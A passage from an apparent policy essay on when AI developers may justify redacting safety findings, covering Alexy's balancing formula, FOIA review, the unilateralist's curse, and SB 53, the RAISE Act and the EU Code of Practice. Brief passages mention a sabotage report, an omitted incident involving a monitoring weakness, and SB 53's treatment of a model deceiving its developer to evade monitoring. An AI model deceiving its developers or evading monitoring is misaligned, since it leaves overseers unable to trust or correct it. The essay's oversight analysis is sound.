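Alexy also offers a finer scale with nine grades, which double from 1 to 256. Suppose the developer in the threshold case uses this scale to grade the possible attack at 256, a very serious harm, and the loss of the warning at 64, which is at the lower end of serious. If the other numbers stay the same, the result is (64 × 2 × 1) / (256 × 4 × ¼), or ½, and the developer may keep its secret. The result on the three-grade scale was 2, although nothing new has been learned about the model or the danger.

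A critic could answer that hiding the warning would leave people open to the same attack, so both harms should be assigned 256, and the result is 2 again. This is the earlier disagreement about whether secrecy can contribute to a catastrophe. The formula helps identify that disagreement but can't resolve it.

Alexy accepts much of this criticism. He uses numbers only to illustrate the structure of an argument, and says the real premises are judgments about how serious, important and well supported each claim is. He also rejects very fine scales, because nobody could understand or justify a grade such as "seriously slightly moderate". But if the grades are only a ranking, multiplying them means very little, because a ranking doesn't establish that a serious harm is twice as bad as a moderate one. A ranking alone can settle a case only if no factor favours the losing side. Neither case in the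 table meets this condition, because the abstract weights favour secrecy and the reliability of the evidence favours openness.

Balancing also gives freedom to whoever does it. In *Robert Alexy's balancing*, Peixoto lists some of the powers it gives a judge, such as deciding which principles are relevant and how much each one weighs. He concludes that the method is illegitimate under the rule of law because it doesn't control those powers. In a later essay, *Total Freedom*, Tsakyrakis suggests that judges like proportionality because it eases their worries about their own legitimacy, and that we would be better off without it.

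Others think the critics go too far. An essay on the website Law and Other Things, *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review*, agrees with Tsakyrakis that some kinds of balancing are objectionable but denies that proportionality requires them. *On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to another critic, argues that the proposed alternatives are either unconvincing or are themselves forms of proportionality. This second argument is strong when applied to AI secrecy, because a rule that developers must publish every result, or may withhold anything hazardous, still reflects a judgment about how much danger public knowledge is worth. Whoever writes the rule makes that judgment once, for every case, and usually without showing the reasoning.

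Peixoto's objection is harder to answer when a developer does the balancing. Alexy's defence of judges depends on their giving reasons that other people can examine, and a company that chooses all six grades in private gives none. The company could publish the grades and a one-sentence explanation of each without revealing the hazardous finding. Readers could then challenge a particular grade, such as a ½ for evidence that seems to deserve only ¼.

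## Who can judge a secrecy claim when the evidence is secret?

Readers can challenge a developer's published reasons only up to a point, because the evidence for those reasons is usually part of what the developer is withholding. Suppose a company redacts a prompt from its report because it says the prompt still defeats other companies' safeguards. The best proof would be to print the prompt and let people try it, but that would cause the harm the company wants to prevent. If the claim is false, outsiders can't show that either. Somebody other than the company has to read the prompt in private, and the public then has to decide how far to trust that reader.

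US judges have done this kind of reading for about half a century under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The Act covers test results that an agency produced or received, but not a private developer's own files. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for records about the White House's unpublished testing framework.

### How US courts test an agency's reasons

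An agency that refuses to release a record must show that one of nine exemptions covers it. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute makes secret, and Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. The judge decides the question afresh and is supposed to read the exemptions narrowly.

That still leaves the requester arguing about a document they have never seen. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a law professor wanted government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The appeals court in Washington required an itemised list that linked each thing withheld to a particular exemption and a reason. Lawyers now call such a list a Vaughn index. If a federal agency held the records on Heron 2, the invented model from earlier, part of its index might look like this:

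| Record | What the agency withholds | Exemption | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report, 40 pages | Scores for particular viruses, on 3 pages | 1 | Officials classified them because they show where the model is strongest |
| Log of prompts, 12 pages | Everything | 4 | Rivals could copy the developer's methods |
| Email between two officials, 1 page | Two sentences | 5 (internal deliberations) | They discuss a decision that nobody had yet made |

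A requester could challenge the second entry without seeing the prompts. The agency's reason is commercial and unrelated to danger. Fear of rivals hardly explains why the agency also withheld the dates, and agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

Since 2016 agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm to the interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. Congress added this rule because it thought agencies were overusing the exemptions. The D.C. Circuit, the same Washington appeals court, applied it strictly in 2021, in a case about FBI agents posing as journalists. The court required the FBI to explain how disclosure "would", not just "could", damage its internal discussions. The FBI had predicted that its staff would "hesitate to offer their candid and conscientious opinions". The court pointed out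 that the same official had used nearly the same sentence in an unrelated case in 2008.

This standard would improve developers' redactions by ruling out justifications that repeat a stock phrase about malicious actors in every report. A developer could still group similar passages, as the court allows agencies to do, if it explained the harm of disclosing each group.

But a better explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. When the FBI case returned to the lower court, the judge accepted fuller government statements about one of the disputed records, a draft report, according to the Department of Justice's *Reps. Comm. for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2022). The government had improved its account of the draft, but the draft itself had not changed.

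The 2016 rule does not apply to Exemption 3, and it adds little for classified records. The American Society of Access Professionals' *Updates from the Courts* describes a 2024 ruling on "Havana syndrome", a set of unexplained illnesses among US officials abroad. The judge held that foreseeable harm is "always present" when the government has properly classified a record, because officials may classify only information whose release would do significant harm. This reasoning is logical, but it lets an agency largely avoid the foreseeable-harm test by classifying an AI evaluation, unless a judge is willing to question the classification.

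### Private inspection and deference

A judge who doubts an agency's account can read the records in private (in camera inspection). In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not do this to check whether officials had properly classified a document. Congress amended the law to allow it the following year, over President Ford's veto.

Judges still rarely inspect withheld records and settle most cases on sworn statements. In *Evans Law PLLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado repeated the usual rule that inspection "should not be resorted to as a matter of course". The case concerned records about Hunter Biden, and the judge did compare some redactions with the originals. The judge also rejected the government's claim that a chart was lawyers' preparation for litigation, because officials had written it to brief an incoming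 administration. The government still kept the relevant parts secret under another exemption, relying partly on a declaration the requesters could not read.

Courts generally accept an agency's national security explanation for secrecy if it is "logical" or "plausible". This deference makes some sense, because a judge knows much less than the CIA about foreign spies and a mistaken release could get someone killed. But plausibility is a low standard for claims about AI, because almost any detail could plausibly help somebody cause harm. An intelligence agency may well know who is trying to build a weapon, but it may know less than a university virologist about whether a particular answer from a model would help them.

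Judges can get expert help without making the material public. In a 1980s suit over the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, the judge appointed a lawyer with intelligence experience to sort a sample of the documents and set out the arguments on each side. A court reviewing AI records could likewise appoint a biologist with a security clearance. The biologist would need to be free of recent ties to the developer and the agency, and such a person could be hard to find in so small a field.

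### A thousand pages about a bank

A long dispute over HSBC closely resembles the AI problem. In 2012 the bank accepted responsibility for failing to guard against money laundering and agreed to an outside monitor to avoid prosecution. The monitor's 2015 report, more than a thousand pages long, described weaknesses that criminals might exploit, as a report on failed AI safeguards would. The journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed, sued for the report in 2019, and the government withheld all of it.

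The appeals court sent *Leopold v. United States Department of Justice* back to the trial court in 2024. Rogers (2024) wrote for the court that the government had not explained why releasing each portion of the document would do harm. A judge in an earlier case had already ordered redactions that he considered sufficient, so the trial judge read that redacted version in private.

The judge's findings in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, amount to a careful necessity test. He found that the redactions already removed most of what would help a criminal. For example, the government had objected to releasing criticism of some software, but the software's name was missing, and the judge couldn't see how anyone would exploit the faults of an unnamed product. A few more redactions would deal with the remaining passages. He was equally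 sceptical that weaknesses from 2015 would still shake confidence in the bank, because the government had not explained why that risk would last a decade.

The judge nevertheless let the government withhold the whole report, including long descriptions of the monitor's procedures that would help no criminal. Foreign regulators had shared information believing that the whole report would stay secret, and the UK's financial regulator swore that it might refuse to share information in future if any of the report came out. Redaction could not prevent that harm, because releasing any part of the report would cause it. The judge added that he had seen "not a hint" of an attempt to hide embarrassing failures. The journalists have appealed again. *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*, from the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supports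 the government.

An AI testing institute could make the same argument, that developers will stop giving it access to their models if any part of a report becomes public. The fear is reasonable where testing is voluntary. But the argument applies equally to a harmless sentence and a weapon design, so the necessity step can no longer distinguish what needs to stay secret from what doesn't. A reviewer should therefore also ask whether the institute needed to promise so much secrecy. Before agreeing to test the model, it could have reserved the right to publish its main findings.

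### Exemptions that leave out the public interest

Most FOIA exemptions have no equivalent of the balancing step. In Rogers's words, Congress "balanced those interests in nine exemptions", so judges mostly don't balance them again. Privacy is the main exception. The Colorado judge, for example, had to weigh the privacy of people named in the Biden records against what the public would learn about the government's conduct from their names.

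Suppose an agency learns that safeguards have failed on a model that hospitals use, and that releasing the finding would harm the developer commercially. If Exemption 4 covers the finding, a judge can't order its release on the ground that hospitals need it, however many are at risk.

The lack of balancing can also force disclosure of dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a Washington State resident requested maps and data about explosives stored at a nearby naval base. The Navy feared that they would help an attacker. The Supreme Court accepted that this was a strong interest but ruled against the Navy, eight to one, because the exemption it cited covers only personnel matters. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. To withhold a hazardous but unclassified AI result, officials must fit it into another category, such as commercial confidentiality,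 and give the public a reason that has little to do with the danger.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 is closer to a proportionality test. Under most of its exemptions, a public body may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must release the information. This test applies to the exemptions for national security, commercial interests, and health and safety. An independent Information Commissioner can read the disputed material and order its release, and a tribunal can hear appeals partly in private.

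AISI is part of a government department, so the Act covers it. But the Act has an absolute exemption for information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, which could include some of what AISI knows about hacking. The ordinary test also doesn't apply to material that a developer supplied in confidence, although the public interest can still excuse a breach of confidence.

### Reviewers for a company's own redactions

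No judge reads the full text when a developer redacts its own report. Navaie would give that role to a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert. The members would sign the five-part justification and the entry in the public log, so critics would know whom to question.

Anyone could appeal on the grounds that a restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date had passed. At least half of the members hearing the appeal would have to be new. For claims that a developer uses to justify deploying a model, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical experiments.

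The membership rules are the weak point. One of the three members is the lead researcher, who has an interest in how the study looks. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the relevant knowledge is proprietary, and the safety reviewer need only be independent of the study. For routine research claims, all three members could therefore work for the company. Navaie does require a named outsider when a claim concerns catastrophic risk. A simple further step would be to let the lead researcher present the case for secrecy but not vote on it.

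METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage was arranged differently. METR read the full text and could comment publicly on the redactions, but Anthropic had the final decision on them. This gives readers an outsider's opinion of text they can't see. Readers would learn more if the reviewer counted the redactions it disagreed with instead of giving a general assurance. If a reviewer wrote, for example, "We read 30 redactions, and we would have printed two of them," readers could ask the company about those two, and the statement would reveal nothing hazardous.

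Reading the withheld text may not be enough to judge a secrecy claim. A reviewer can't tell whether a redacted prompt still works without trying it on the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. The lowest lets them question the model but gives them little information about it, while the highest lets them inspect its internal workings and retrain it. The lowest level might be enough to check a claim about a prompt, but a claim that a training recipe is dangerous could require the highest.

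Reviewers with little time can check a random sample. If 10% of a company's redactions are unjustified, a reviewer who examines 20 of them has about an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). This works only if someone other than the company chooses the sample and the reviewer can recognise an unjustified redaction.

### The unilateralist's curse

Every additional reader is also another person who might release the secret. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe what happens when any member of a group can act for everyone. They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Although all of them mean well, the most optimistic one decides for the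 whole group.

Suppose five people hold a dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all five keep it secret is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

The single holder is more likely to make the opposite mistake. If each person also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless finding to be dangerous, the result depends on who has to agree.

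| Who decides | Chance of releasing a dangerous finding | Chance of withholding a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five may release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree to release it | 0.001% | 41% |

The unilateralist's curse is a good argument against letting everyone who has seen a hazardous output decide alone whether to publish it, but it gives little support for leaving the decision to the developer. A majority vote is less likely than the developer to publish something that should stay secret, and also less likely to withhold something that should be published. A developer also has more reason to hide its failures than its successes.

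The majority's advantage depends on the five people making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same briefing from the developer, they may judge little better than one person. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should talk to one another and often defer to the group's judgment, which works best when members form their own views first.

The same arithmetic applies over time. If five successive committees each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a weapon design, the chance that at least one of them releases it is again 41%. Appeals and review dates therefore carry some risk, particularly since nobody can appeal against a release. For the most dangerous material, a committee should reopen the question only when there is a new fact, such as a working fix or proof that the design is already public.

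The problem grows when many employees could become whistleblowers. If 500 employees know a dangerous secret and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly publishing it, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will. Forbidding them all to speak would leave the company as the only judge of its secrecy claim. A confidential channel to a body that can handle hazardous material avoids both problems, because an employee can show the full evidence to someone outside the company without publishing it.

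In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for something similar in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators, a company's board and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

A channel for complaints about secret work must not run through the people it is meant to check. US intelligence staff can take urgent complaints to an inspector general. If the inspector general finds a complaint credible, it goes to the head of the agency, who must forward it to Congress. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress.

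### Making the decision public

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that a secret is justified only if people have used an open process to justify keeping it. This principle doesn't require the public to see hazardous material. Voters can approve of unmarked police cars, for example, without knowing which cars they are.

An AI developer could follow this principle by publishing its redaction rules and disclosing each redaction, with the type of reason for it and the names of those who approved it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report partly did this by telling readers that the company had removed an incident and that its own model had objected. If the report had omitted the incident without saying so, nobody outside the company could have complained.

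When even the existence of records is sensitive, US agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that they hold any, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Justice Department gave one about investigative records in the Biden case but later withdrew it. Such a response hides the individual decision, but courts have published the rules for when an agency may give one. A developer in the same position could publish its rule for concealing items completely and a yearly count of those items, without naming their subjects.

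Thompson's principle isn't enough to show that a redaction is right. People may approve a sensible rule and never find out that the company applied it to a harmless paragraph. Someone still has to check the hidden text against the rule.

### When a reviewer loses access

Whoever makes that comparison usually needs the developer's cooperation. A private evaluator that criticises too many redactions may not get the next contract, and it knows this without an explicit threat. A government institute is more independent of the company but can be vulnerable to other governments.

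On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US officials had tested them, according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026). It was the second time in a month that AISI had gone without a new Anthropic model. *Politico* relied on unnamed sources, and the companies had not confirmed the story when Kelly wrote, but a senior US official defended the request and said it was the policy for every new frontier model.

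The request was reportedly for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay can still defeat the purpose of testing before release, because AISI can't warn anybody about a model it hasn't seen. AISI lost its place because another government wanted to go first. Nobody had suggested that it was careless with secrets or bad at its work. The public was left to depend on US officials, who had not published their rules for testing.

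A legal right of access would protect a reviewer better than a company's goodwill, though a British law might not bind an American company under pressure from Washington. Having several reviewers in different countries would help, as long as one government could not delay them all. Reviewers can also report what they requested but did not receive. If AISI published the dates on which it requested and received each model, readers would know which releases it had been unable to check, and attackers would learn nothing about the models.

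## Do current AI laws test the redactions developers make?

A developer's promise to redact only what is dangerous is more credible if somebody can penalise the developer for redacting too much. California, New York and the European Union have rules on what the largest AI developers must publish about severe risks and what they may leave out. California and New York allow only redactions that are "necessary", while the EU relies on officials who read the full text. None of the three requires anyone to weigh the protection a redaction gives against what the public loses by it.

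### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that covers their danger thresholds. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

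*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the Act, lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. These are the only permitted grounds, so the list works like the first step of the proportionality test. It doesn't include avoiding embarrassment or the fear that rivals will speed up.

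SB 53's requirement that redactions be "necessary" limits those made for public safety, because a developer can't black out a whole page to hide one line. But it barely limits redactions made to protect trade secrets, because publishing a trade secret destroys it, so hiding it is always necessary. Suppose a company's method for filtering weapons questions is a trade secret, and describing it would reveal that the filter works only in English. The company could redact the description under SB 53 no matter how much the public needed to know. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point because it considers the public benefit of publishing commercially sensitive text.

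Developers must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The description is a little like a Vaughn index, but developers only have to give as much detail as the reasons for the redaction allow, and they decide how much that is.

A larger gap is that the Act requires only summaries of risk assessments. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of its summary has arguably redacted nothing and so need not explain the omission. The main safeguard is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the developer of Heron 2 published the score of 54% but left out the interval that reached past its 60% threshold, a court might well find that misleading. Failing to mention a test at all would be harder to call misleading.

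Nobody outside the company automatically sees the full text. Martinez (2025) notes that the right to redact covers only published documents, not what developers send to the state. But developers send the state rather little. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The Act exempts all of these from the state's public records law without requiring anyone to assess whether a particular report is dangerous.

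Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. To win a case about redaction, the Attorney General would presumably have to show that an unnecessary redaction makes a document non-compliant. The Act implies this but does not state it.

The Attorney General would also need to learn what was redacted, and the best source may be an employee who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report and could point to the exact passage. Developers cannot legally punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General about a suspected violation of the Act, if they have reasonable cause. Other employees, such as communications staff, might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

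### New York's version

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded almost identically to California's.

Some differences elsewhere in the Act matter for secrecy. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which makes it harder to rely on harmless-sounding generalities. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including ones that require developers to publish more or to send the office their frameworks.

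An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have given New York's Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The new office could largely restore that access by requiring developers to submit full copies of their frameworks. Somebody independent could then compare the full and redacted texts. The full copies would also become state records, and the Act's exemptions from New York's freedom-of-information law cover incident reports and internal-use assessments but do not mention frameworks. A journalist could therefore request a full framework and go to court if the office refused. The office could still claim the ordinary exemptions for trade secrets and for records that could endanger somebody's life, but a judge could check whether they applied.

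### The EU's two audiences

The EU's AI Act requires providers to evaluate systemic risks but not to publish the results. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has rules on publishing them. It is one chapter of a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the Act, and the European Commission describes it as relevant to only a small number of providers.

A company that signs the chapter gives the Commission's AI Office its full framework and a report on each model. It may redact the model report only where national security law requires. This fills the largest gap in the California Act, because an official can read what companies withhold from the public.

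The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Under the Code somebody has to show that publication is necessary, whereas California requires the developer to show that secrecy is necessary. The Code sets a far stricter standard for safety itself. Under its opening principles, signatories are expected to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

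Article 78 of the AI Act governs what officials do with the reports, but does not test whether a developer's redactions were justified. Officials must protect trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and the conduct of investigations, and may demand only the data they strictly need. These duties are sensible, and companies would share less without them. If the AI Office found that a signatory had hidden a harmless but important finding, it could press the company to publish it, but would have to be careful about what it told anyone else.

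An outsider can ask the Commission for a report under the EU's access-to-documents rules and can sue if it refuses. Under those rules, commercial interests give way to an overriding public interest in disclosure, so the Commission has to balance the two when the objection is that the report contains trade secrets. The rules have no such override for public security, which is the ground a developer worried about weapons would want the Commission to use.

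According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, far more than California's $1 million. However, the fine is for breaching the Act, which doesn't require the public summary, so a signatory that redacts its summary too heavily probably risks little more than questions from the AI Office.

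| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Must the redaction be necessary? | Yes | Yes | Publication must be necessary instead |
| Does anyone weigh the public's loss? | No | No | Not under the Code |
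| Who sees the full text? | Nobody outside the company as a matter of course | Nobody yet; the new office could require it | The AI Office |
| Who can challenge it? | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, but only for breaching the Act |

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) mentions one bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, but it concerns training data and the collection of user data. Executive Order 14409, which led to the White House's testing framework, did not create a public reporting duty like California's. Federal law can preempt SB 53, so a weaker federal statute could remove California's redaction rule without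 replacing it.

### The incident missing from Anthropic's report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out an incident. If California's SB 53 covered this redaction, Anthropic would have to tell readers roughly what kind of material it had removed and which of the permitted grounds applied. One sentence might be enough, perhaps saying that the incident involved a weakness in monitoring that engineers had not yet fixed. Anthropic would also have to justify removing the whole incident by explaining why even the abstracted version that its model Mythos 5 had suggested would endanger somebody. The model's other objection, that the incident was unusually informative about alignment, would not matter under the Act, which does not weigh what readers lose.

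The blacked-out appendix title in Anthropic's February report would be easier to deal with. The company could leave the title hidden and add a label such as "details of current security controls", so that readers would know which ground for the redaction to question.

But SB 53 may not cover either redaction. Its redaction rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act, which are the framework and the summaries released with a new model. Anthropic could argue that a long periodic risk report goes beyond what the Act requires. If so, developers would not have to justify redactions in their most informative documents. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because a company that faced penalties for redacting a voluntary report might stop writing one. The Act's ban on misleading statements still applies to voluntary reports, so a redaction that misled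 readers about catastrophic risk could be unlawful.

The missing incident might also have been reportable. The Act counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If that happened, the Office of Emergency Services should have received a report. The public wouldn't know, because such reports are confidential. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, but only with the information anonymised and aggregated.

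### When a duty to publish is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits these disclosure duties, because a developer can challenge them as compelled speech. The state then has to justify how much disclosure it requires, much as a developer should have to justify how much it keeps secret.

Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the result often depends on which of three standards the judges choose. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what somebody must say, and few laws survive it. Commercial speech usually gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, from the case *Zauderer*, applies to disclosures of uncontroversial facts. These disclosures must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

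The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, used the lenient test in 2019 to uphold a city's warnings about radiation from mobile phones. It has since become more sceptical. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how their terms of service "define and address" hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar topics, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The same year it blocked a law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. In both cases the judges applied strict scrutiny because they thought the state was making companies give opinions.

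The early test case for AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data covering 12 topics. The developer xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the summaries were commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. He applied intermediate scrutiny and thought it too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

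xAI argued too that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough for him to rule in its favour, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A regulator could reasonably ask for the same precision from a developer that redacts a report on this ground.

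The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force while the appeal is pending. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

A climate case that the same court decided on 9 November partly answers her. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two California laws on emissions and climate risk. The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, treating these reports as factual commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of them to "product warnings in capital markets". The court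 also accepted studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

The judges rejected two other duties under strict scrutiny. One would have made companies report emissions by suppliers and customers, which the court considered too remote from the companies' own business. The other would have made them publish assessments of the financial risks they face from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw these assessments as predictions and value judgments about a politically contested subject. The court thought the state could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

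SB 53 requires some disclosures of each kind. A test score is a fact about the company's product, much like its emissions. A summary of catastrophic risk is a prediction about something that has never happened, and the state has defined what counts as a catastrophe. It helps California that developers choose their own thresholds and methods, so the state does not impose its own view of how dangerous a model is. But the link to commerce is weaker than in the climate case. An investor might care about a company's emissions for financial reasons, whereas the people a biological weapon would kill need not be the developer's customers. A court could therefore decide that SB 53's risk summaries are not commercial speech.

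The state would then have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Against voluntary reporting, it can cite the legislature's finding, when it passed SB 53, that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient. California also can't easily replace the reports with its own tests, since it has no access to unreleased models. It would be much harder to prove that the reports prevent catastrophes, and there may never be a figure like 7% for that effect.

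The redaction clause probably helps SB 53 survive such a challenge. A law that lets companies protect trade secrets and security requires less speech than one that doesn't, and it gives them less reason to claim the state has taken their property. SB 53 also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force where it can. In the climate case, a lower court still has to decide whether the valid emissions duties can survive without the invalid one. The climate ruling was preliminary and the panel was divided, so a larger group of judges or the Supreme Court may still disagree.

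Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgments. This is good legal advice, but facts alone would leave out much of what readers need. For example, Anthropic could not tell from its scores alone whether its model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it had to make a judgment.

The same problem affects any attempt to add the missing balancing step. A law would be easier to challenge if it forced a developer to publish a judgment, such as that the danger of printing a passage outweighs the public's interest in it, rather than a fact, such as that the developer removed nine passages to protect trade secrets.

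A legislature could instead require the developer to give the full report to an official, who would weigh secrecy against disclosure. Such a law could still be challenged even if the report stayed confidential, as California's law requiring companies to assess risks to children was, although those assessments would have gone to the Attorney General in confidence. But California's law required companies to write down new opinions, while a developer here would hand over a report it had already written.

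## Does the secrecy of the White House's AI testing framework pass the test?

The White House has rules for testing advanced AI models before their release, and it has shown them only to selected companies. These are government records, so the public can request them under FOIA. Officials can make a good case for keeping the test methods secret, and a reasonable case for not naming the organisations that get early access to models, at least for a while. They have a much weaker case for hiding the rules of the review and the legal authority behind it.

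### An order with one classified part

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

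Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" that receive the model early. Those partners get the model after the government's 30 days, so everyone else may wait longer.

The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. Its instructions for the framework mention confidentiality and nondisclosure, but as conditions on the government's access to a developer's model. These conditions protect the developer's secrets rather than the framework.

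The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing, though companies soon had reason to question how voluntary the process would be. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models. Access to one, Mythos 5, returned at first only for undisclosed trusted partners, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by the advocacy group that later sued to obtain the framework. OpenAI also agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

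A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House announced it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE, but did not name the participants or disclose the terms on which they joined.

### Sixty pages, all withheld

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August White House staff went through it with selected companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. An unnamed official had already told Axios, about unclassified material in general, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

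On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the framework, GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, and records of each programme's participants and legal authority (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. It said it would then release the records "subject to FOIA Exemptions", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026).

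Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds, and seeks only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, which revealed almost nothing except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows this with screenshots of page after page of grey boxes.

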